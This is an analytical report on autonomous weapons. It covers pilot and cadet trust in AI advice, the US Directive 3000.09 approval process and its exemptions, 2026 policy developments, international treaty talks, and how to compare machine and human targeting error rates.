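These figures probably greatly overstate distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

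They also cite the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that its Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The Navy's investigation does not support that claim, although the crew did disregard the correct altitude on their consoles.

Too much intervention can also cause failures. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 students and faculty members play a reconnaissance game, each flying one aircraft while a simple AI program flew another. Seven directed the AI aircraft's every move and neglected their own. They often became overwhelmed and either took heavy damage to their own aircraft or failed the round.

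A pilot's distrust of an armed unmanned aircraft does more harm in some missions than in others. Suppose a CCA proposes 100 attacks, of which 95 are right, and a wary pilot rejects four of the five wrong ones and 19 of the 95 right ones. This may be acceptable when the targets are parked launchers that another aircraft can attack tomorrow. If the CCA is protecting a crewed fighter, some of those 19 refusals could get a pilot killed.

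### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI agents in the X-62A, also studied the people who flew with them. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the programme's aim as finding out how well pilots and AI trust each other in a dogfight. In the first phase, researchers led by the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and their physical responses. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* says the next step was to compare this trust with what the software could do.

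Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in real aircraft, using nine combat scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, then compared these measurements with what the pilots said about their trust.

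The study showed that researchers can measure signs of trust while a pilot is flying. It did not show whether the pilots trusted the agent too much or too little, a question Highland and colleagues left for later work. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may be complacent or may have judged correctly that it needs little checking. To tell which, researchers would have to know how often the agent was wrong and whether the pilot noticed.

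Questionnaires are easier to run but may not predict behaviour. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) had 17 active-duty military aviators complete four trials in a simulator that required them to handle several tasks at once. Their reported trust was not enough to predict how much they used the automation, though a study of 17 people can easily miss a moderate connection. Trust also changes over time, so a questionnaire from the first week may be a poor guide to trust in the tenth. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how trust forms and fades during autonomous flights with a pilot aboard.

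### What improves supervision?

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied people's trust directly. Most concentrated on features of the machine, such as explanations and reliability, which the paper describes as necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust. Later experiments have tested several ways to help the person.

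*Explanations and joint training.* Bowers and colleagues divided their 60 players into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about how the AI worked and what it was good at, another practised with it for a round, and the third did neither. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous job of identifying enemy weapons. Both prepared groups did this more than the third group in the early rounds. But average scores differed negligibly given how much individual scores varied, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the third group.

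Practice made people more willing to use the AI's automatic mode, but they also reported more effort and frustration. Many participants who read the documents avoided risk by leaving all the dangerous work to the AI, which gave them steady scores but kept them from the highest ones. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with practice, though they did not test the combination. Their participants were mostly keen gamers who faced no real danger, so pilots might respond differently.

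In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the source was described as still in testing. Both sources were wrong equally often, so the label changed how much cadets relied on the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Kahn and colleagues see the difference in reliance as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if the label were informative. A confidence display on an aircraft would have the same flaw as the label if the software assigned high confidence to mistakes.

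*Help with attention.* Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied pilots during live combat manoeuvres in which control by autonomous agents was simulated. The pilots had to monitor the autonomy while doing other combat tasks. A system that helped them divide their attention between the two improved their task performance, raised their trust and lowered their workload.

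| Measure | Behaviour or performance | Reported feelings and workload |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation (Bowers and colleagues) | Players changed tactics sooner; no clear change in scores | Some players still wary of the automatic mode |
| Practice with the AI (Bowers and colleagues) | More use of the automatic mode; no clear change in scores | More effort and frustration |
| "Extensively tested" label (Kahn and colleagues) | Cadets followed advice more, whether right or wrong | Not the point of the comparison |
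| Attention aid (Smith and Schnell) | Better task performance | More trust, lower workload |

Only the attention aid clearly improved performance, but that doesn't show that pilots caught more of the machine's mistakes, since a pilot can do better at other tasks by watching the machine less. The rise in trust is not evidence either way, because more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the machine too little.

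### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is trying to build trust in the CCA by putting pilots beside the developers and test teams while the aircraft and its software are still changing. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, and two other officers want pilots to see the software behave correctly repeatedly in varied situations, which they call "sets and reps" (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises key to trust between operators and CCAs (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

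The pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but they asked for less as they gained confidence, especially in virtual environments. The officers present this as progress because it reduces the burden on the pilot. They may well be right, since a pilot reading six streams of data has little time for any of them, but automation bias would produce the same change. The unit could test which explanation is correct by planting known errors in simulated missions, such as an airliner labelled as a bomber, and counting how many the pilots catch before and after the extra practice.

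Another difficulty with early exposure is that the software keeps changing. Jensen wants his pilots to fly, criticise the software and return the next day to an improved version. This should produce better software, but a pilot's sense of how it behaves comes from versions that have since been replaced. Jensen also wants the software to explain in "pilot language" what it did and why after each flight, which could help pilots keep up with the changes.

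In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) describes supervising such software. On the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, it only had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on the map. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, the pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. A surprising manoeuvre could also be a good one. If part of a patrol area closes, for example, the software may cut a corner to cover more ground where a person would follow the boundary.

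The pilot argues that existing manuals teach operators to do little more than approve or veto, so operators under stress will reject anything they do not understand. The pilot proposes a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. This seems sensible for manoeuvres, because a wrong turn can usually be corrected. An unexpected choice of target is different because it can lead to a missile launch, which cannot be undone. In the future the pilot envisions, the software would not select targets or use weapons.

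Others expect people to step back further. In September 2026, Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. The same month, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, told an Air Force conference that people should begin in the loop but eventually just start the system and stay out of the loop. He reasoned that drones attack in large numbers and leave seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). Hiatt's company would benefit from such a change, but having one pilot supervise six CCAs also suggests pressure to reduce human involvement. His argument concerns defence against incoming drones, where waiting is dangerous, and does not carry over easily to an aircraft that is looking for something to attack.

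### Is approval the same as control?

The Air Force says that only a human operator can decide to release a CCA's weapons. On this view, a person who can refuse an attack is in charge of it and answerable for it. Kahn and colleagues add that over-reliance on the machine comes mainly from human error and training, which militaries can improve. Their main exception is an organisation whose procedures require operators to follow the machine without thinking.

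Critics, including Dorsey and Bo (cited by Kahn and colleagues), warn that badly introduced AI could turn operators from decision-makers into passive recipients of its output. A pilot who sees only a symbol and a button approves a label without judging whether it is right. Some critics argue that this could undermine compliance with the laws of war.

The quantity of output gives the critics a good argument. ExecutiveGov reports that in Air Force experiments in 2025, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. A commander who gave each solution ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to read them all. In practice the commander would look at a few, so the software that ranked them would have made much of the decision. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit with the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell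 that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That saves labor, but it may also leave far fewer people to notice a mistake.

Militaries could partly test whether human approval amounts to real control. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, of which ten are wrong. A supervisor who approves 98% of the right ones and 98% of the wrong ones leaves the share of wrong attacks at 10%, the same as with no supervisor. One who approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones lets through 81 right attacks and three wrong ones, which cuts the share to under 4%. Both supervisors have the same button and legal authority. The difference between a supervisor's approval rates for right and wrong attacks shows how much their judgement adds, and an air force could measure it in a simulator.

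The officials' best reply is that people also exercise control before the final approval, by choosing the area, the type of target and the level of certainty they require. Lavender, a system that Israel used to recommend targets in Gaza, may be an example. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people did control the strikes, but much of that control lay with the commanders who set the threshold. A supervisor who checked each target against that threshold could not have corrected it if it was too low.

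## Who decides that a weapon is dependable enough to use?

Officials decide whether a weapon can enter service before any pilot or operator supervises it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the main rules for approving autonomous weapons. Unless the weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces start to use it.

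### One weapon through the American review

Suppose the US Air Force wants to buy the aircraft from the radar mission. The office in charge of the programme must first decide how the Air Force intends to use it. The Department of Defense requires a senior review if the aircraft has even one mode in which the software is meant to choose the radar, but not if the aircraft is purely semi-autonomous. If the office is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of policy, legal, testing and military staff that the 2023 directive created.

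This gives the office some room to avoid the review, because the same software could support either mode. An office with a borderline design, such as drones that hunt for the scattered members of a tank formation, has an incentive to call it semi-autonomous. The main safeguard is a requirement that the department's purchasing rules make officials document any decision that a weapon is exempt.

Suppose the Air Force does want the autonomous mode. Research and early experiments need no senior approval. Formal development begins after the preliminary design review, and by then the office needs the agreement of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the aircraft enters service, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place. The main things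 they must verify are:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system and training let them do so |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Harm to non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risk | Testing matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement |
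| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A final legal review is complete |

At the first review, the officials mostly judge a design and plans. The office would have to explain, for example, what the aircraft would do if it detected two emitters instead of one. At the second review, the office would have to show how the aircraft behaved when testers set out a decoy.

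The directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons and weapons exempt from the senior review. Testers must try cyber-attacks on the system, check that any AI is robust enough to meet its design requirements, and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Any change to the system after the first round of operational tests requires enough further testing to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

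However, the directive does not specify how reliable a weapon has to be. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated, and it has the research official oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Suppose testers report 300 varied missions without a wrong attack, which supports a failure rate below about 1 in 100. The officials could reasonably accept that rate for a weapon meant for use over open sea and reject it for one meant for use near a town. So an outsider who learns that a weapon passed the review still doesn't know what error rate the officials accepted.

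They also have discretion over updates. A new version needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. A retrained recognition network might need a new review if the officials approved one particular network, but it might not if they approved "software that recognises air-defence radars", even if it made different mistakes from the old one. The engineers would have to retest it either way, but the three officials might never see the results.

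### Exemptions and the waiver

Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, with the same limit on targets;
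- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers.

Breaking Defense gives Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as examples of the first kind. The best-documented mistakes by automated weapons therefore involve systems that the senior review would not cover. The exemption makes sense in that a crew facing a salvo of missiles may have no time to approve each shot. But it depends on what the weapon is for, not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, and the number of friendly aircraft was the problem in 2003.

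The 2023 directive extended this exemption to weapons located away from the base they defend. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, such a weapon may still fire even though its remote operator cannot see what is happening and nobody is on site to intervene.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, objects more to the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. He told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting that drone. An aircraft sent to destroy a radar would probably not qualify, because its purpose is to attack. But a drone that patrols the same valley and attacks any radar that starts to track it might qualify, and either aircraft could mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar. Limiting the exemption to attacks on equipment also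 protects people less than it seems to, because tanks and trucks usually have people inside.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. The waiver applies to the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The rules on testing and legal review are in other parts of the directive, so an urgent weapon still formally needs tests, but a waiver removes the people best placed to say that the tests were inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

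### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to control them manually. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the same point about the 2012 version and notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

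The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation. Commanders and operators can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends the radar aircraft into one valley for two hours, with orders to destroy any radar of one type, could meet the requirement without approving any individual attack.

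A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a report carried by NDTV. That may accurately describe current practice, and the Air Force's rule for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is a similar commitment. But such commitments could change without anyone rewriting the directive.

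### How often has anyone used the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the original directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or any that did had received a waiver.

Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has declined to say which weapons it has reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior official as saying in August of that year, "We have started that process", but the official would not give details because they were classified. Congress may know more, because the department must send the defence committees a report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional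 Research Service.

The public therefore has no example of a weapon that passed or failed the review. The 2019 statement could mean that the review discouraged offices from proposing risky weapons, that offices designed weapons to fall just outside its scope, or that the technology wasn't ready. The directive sets out a demanding process, but nobody outside the government can check how strictly officials apply it.

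### The changes of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg saw a copy. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes moving from systems where a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

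The same document tells forces not to rely too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The new chapter shows that military planners expect to want the kind of weapons the review covers, but it does not change the review, because doctrine does not approve weapons.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If officials took that literally, it would be a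 stricter test than the current directive's, which is whether the AI is robust according to its design requirements. The radar-image networks whose accuracy fell from 96% to about 20% in new kinds of scene would probably fail the stricter test.

Oddly, the Pentagon was supposed to finish its rules for approving weapons a month before the standard methods for testing national-security AI were due. The 90 days for the new directive ended on 3 September, while the memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the testing methods.

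There is no sign of a published update as of early December 2026. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public. Until a text appears, the public cannot know whether any new rules keep, strengthen or weaken the testing requirements.

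#### Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update. His letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), asks six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow an AI system's recommendation?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to damage American access to bases and airspace abroad?
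3. How is it balancing fast adoption against enemy manipulation designed to cause such accidents?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons?

The questions about manipulation are the most original. Testers usually imagine an enemy who uses a decoy to protect a radar, but Gallego imagines one who wants the aircraft to hit an ally's radar or a village, so that the host country closes its bases to American forces. That enemy needs to succeed only once, so a low average error rate in tests would offer little reassurance.

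#### The Senate's draft rules

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would turn the existing review into law. It would also require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, have a fail-safe that gives a person manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

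The fail-safe would be of little use on an aircraft that has lost its link, since nobody could take control. The Senate committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could matter more. A near miss, such as an aircraft that selected a bus and then lost sight of it, reveals the same fault as a wrong attack without killing anyone. If near misses are 20 times as common as wrong attacks, engineers could learn about most faults much sooner by recording both. No similar public repository exists for AI-guided drones, which is one reason their past mistakes are so hard to study.

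#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for a new military command to speed up the adoption of drones and other autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of starting initial operations by 1 October 2027. The planners want to discuss the command's powers over purchasing with Congress by the end of December and to choose a commander by 7 January.

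Creating a command of this type needs legislation. The memo adds that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The new command could make it less clear who is responsible for testing. Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing their weapons and submitting them for review. A command that buys weapons for everyone is not on that list, although the directive's general policy would still apply to it. The next version of the directive could fix this with one sentence. A conflict of interest would be harder to fix if the people whose job is to field drones quickly also decided how much testing was enough.

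### Legal review, Britain and Geneva

Most countries have nothing like the American senior review, but many must check that new weapons are lawful. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain belongs to the treaty and the United States does not, although the Pentagon requires its own legal reviews.

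A legal review needs much of the same evidence as a reliability review. The laws of war forbid weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, so a lawyer has to know how often the aircraft attacks something else, and where. In the earlier example, searching a smaller area raised the share of correct alarms from 17% to 80%. A lawyer might reject the weapon for the larger area but consider it for the smaller one. Any approval would then have to limit the search area, and it would be of little use if commanders ignored that limit.

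Article 36 gives no error rate either. It leaves each state to review its own weapons, does not require the state to publish the result, and gives no international body the power to check it.

Britain has had a stricter rule than the United States about who picks the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that UK defence officials are debating whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a reason to worry about losing to a faster enemy, but it isn't evidence that a British weapon would choose correctly. Jamming is a better argument for dropping the requirement. If an enemy can cut the link, a drone that must wait for a person to choose its target is useless where Britain might need it most. Semafor reports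 that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when their links are jammed.

Governments have also discussed common rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

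The conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

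The Red Cross wants a binding treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, as well as those that directly target people. But every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so someone would have to decide how much is too much and who measures it. Unless the treaty also set up an inspection body, each government would probably apply the standard to its own weapons, using its own secret test results. The treaty could still help by giving the reviewers inside each government a rule to cite when commanders press them to approve a weapon.

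### Does slow approval cost more lives than it saves?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the case for speed. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. If a weapon would protect soldiers, each month of delay leaves them without it. (The evidence about Russia is less settled than this suggests. The same analysis also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from end to end, and that Russia has come closest.)

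The argument for using a weapon before its tests are finished is strongest during a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new weapon would save five soldiers a month and that its final tests take three months. Fifteen soldiers would die because of the wait. If there is a 20% chance that the tests will reveal a serious fault, waiting saves lives on average only if the fault would have killed more than 75 people. In peacetime the weapon wouldn't save anyone during those three months, so even a small chance of finding a fault can justify the tests.

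This suggests that militaries should do the slow work before a war and keep a quick route for emergencies. The directive roughly does this, since the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for one urgent weapon without changing the rules for others. CSIS mainly wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy now, in training and exercises. The senior review does not apply to early experiments, so the armed forces can do much of this without weakening the review. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to many drones, which would bring more systems under the directive.

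Supporters of speed could answer that an emergency waiver comes too late if cautious officials kept the weapon from being developed, and that factories need years to produce thousands of drones. These are good reasons to shorten the process, but it matters a great deal which part gets shorter. Suppose approval takes nine months, with four spent on test flights and five spent waiting for meetings, documents and signatures. Cutting the waiting to one month loses no evidence. Cutting the flights from 300 to 60 does, because 300 flights without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, while 60 can rule out only a rate above about 5%.

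Approving a weapon quickly can also delay its full use. If it enters service early and then attacks the wrong target, it may face restrictions like those placed on Patriot in 2003, just when troops need it.

There is good evidence of unnecessary delay in some areas. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to reform "historically lengthy approval processes" for weapons that destroy drones. No comparable evidence is public about the senior review of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon will not say which weapons have been through that review, so critics and defenders cannot show whether it has delayed any of them or caught a fault.

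The budget gives a better idea of the government's priorities. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones across the armed forces, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027. According to Liang, the Pentagon's request for that year would also cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. The office oversees the standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. If Congress agrees to both, the Pentagon will have far more weapons to test and much less money for independent checks. The services could do more of the testing themselves, but they would be testing weapons they want to buy.

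In principle, a military could approve weapons on less evidence and compensate by monitoring them closely in service. This would suit software that changes every few weeks. But it requires enough people to collect the data and act on it, and there are signs that the Pentagon has too few. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials from three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The ten projects included tools that are not weapons, and some were at an early stage. The division that helps staff follow the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

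Military Times also reports that in May the Pentagon's inspector general found similar gaps in the department's work on civilian harm. Staff had left or moved to other jobs, and funding for the system that managed the data had ended. Without that data, a fault missed in a shortened review could keep causing wrong attacks that no one connects to each other.

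## Should the machine be held to a perfect standard or compared with people?

The American directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon but does not specify how many wrong attacks are too many. Semafor reports that a senior US special operations officer wants AI to use violence "only where we intend it", which, taken literally, allows no wrong attacks. No military holds its own people to that standard, because pilots and gunners sometimes hit the wrong target. The usual alternative is to accept a machine if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do its job.

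### The case for comparing it with people

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, expects robots to behave better than soldiers in battle, though never perfectly. Arkin (2014) believes that unmanned weapons could reduce atrocities and war crimes. Engineers can build a robot that does not get tired or feel fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge. He has in mind mistakes like that of the *Vincennes* crew, who reported a diving fighter while their consoles showed a climbing airliner.

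A robot also does not need to protect itself. Reason's *Killer Robots* explains that it could therefore hold its fire when it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, and accept risks that few soldiers would. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, adds that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor the conduct of everyone on the battlefield.

Arkin argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that if autonomous weapons do reduce casualties, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He considers a ban premature, but has said he would not oppose one if the weapons proved unable to reduce civilian deaths. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that robots that can fight at close range have less need of high explosives, so they might kill fewer bystanders even if they identified targets no better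 than people do.

Fear and anger explain only some wrongful attacks, though. Suppose crews carry out 100 wrongful attacks, 30 because of fear, anger or exhaustion and 70 because they misidentified the target. A machine would avoid the 30, but if it misidentified targets 50% more often than the crews, it would carry out 105 wrongful attacks, five more than they did.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to doubt that software could obey the laws of war. A commission on drones that he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions when fighting on the ground. The software of the time could not tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas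 article adapted from a June 2026 talk, Omand writes that recent advances in AI have changed his mind.

He starts from what a person has to consider before approving an attack:

- whether the target is legitimate, and how reliable the intelligence about it is;
- what the attack would achieve, and how many civilians it might kill;
- whether there is a less harmful way to do it, and whether it can wait.

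Omand treats these as trade-offs between competing values. Commanders could decide in advance how much weight to give each one, and the software would apply those weights and log the result. Investigators could then see why the machine attacked, and the commander who set the weights would be accountable. A person who decides in three seconds under fire leaves investigators much less to examine. Omand accepts that machines will make mistakes and does not claim that they can be moral agents, but he expects fewer errors overall. He also thinks the problem is easier at sea than in a crowded city.

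Explicit weights would help with proportionality but would do little for the commission's other worry, telling civilians from combatants, which still depends on recognition software. Like Arkin's governor, a system with explicit weights could apply its rules perfectly to a wrong count of civilians. Omand predicts fewer errors but gives no measurements to support this.

Part of his case is about speed, since a warship facing a drone swarm may have only seconds to respond. He also writes that Russia and China have already fielded weapons with no human in the loop, though the public evidence for that is less settled than he suggests. Even if he is right, this would explain why a navy might need such a weapon but wouldn't show that the weapon would choose its targets well.

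### What the comparison would need

Arkin and Omand make claims about numbers, so evidence could in principle settle them. Somebody would have to record how many attacks crews and machines each made, how many were wrong, and in what conditions. They would also need to count the attacks that each called off, because a list of errors would omit the mistakes that a crew recognised in time.

Governments are often poor at collecting data on how well people perform. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm, and the Pentagon let funding for its civilian-harm data system end. The public measurements are not comparable. They cover Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq, West Point cadets identifying aircraft from pictures, and networks sorting radar images of civilian vehicles, but none compared people and machines on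 the same missions.

Even good records could mislead if people and machines did different work. Suppose each made 10,000 attacks, with these invented results:

| | At sea | Over towns | All wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 1 wrong in 1,000 | 180 wrong in 9,000 | 181 |
| Autonomous aircraft | 18 wrong in 9,000 | 40 wrong in 1,000 | 58 |

The aircraft has less than a third as many wrong attacks in total, but its error rate is twice as high as the crews' in both places. It looks better only because it flew most of its missions at sea. Judging it by the total is a likely mistake, since commanders would sensibly give a new weapon the easy missions first.

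A comparison between machines and people also has to count errors per the same unit, such as per engagement or per sortie. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were a large share of its engagements but a tiny share of coalition sorties. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that 60 batteries took part in the 2003 invasion, so the 41,000 sorties could have produced up to about 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Scharre warns that an official might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft per encounter safe, even though it would mean about 250 hits over 2.5 million encounters.

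Comparing the machine with crews would also take many attacks. If crews attack wrongly once in 1,000 attacks and the machine once in 2,000, each would have to make about 47,000 attacks for an 80% chance of showing a statistically clear difference. Few wars would provide that many comparable attacks before the next software update. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) said that constant changes in the technology make it hard to tell whether machines would make war more humane or cause more accidents.

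A simulator could provide the numbers more cheaply, because crews and software could fly identical missions. But crews in a simulator know that nobody is shooting at them, so the test would leave out the fear that Arkin thinks machines would eliminate. It would also leave out any scenery or decoy its designers had not thought of, which would make the machine look more reliable than it is.

#### Which people?

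The comparison also depends on what tools the people have. Scharre calls the choice between humans and automation a false one, because a person using good software may do better than either alone. His example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire in a sector around each one, and a person confirms every target before the gun fires.

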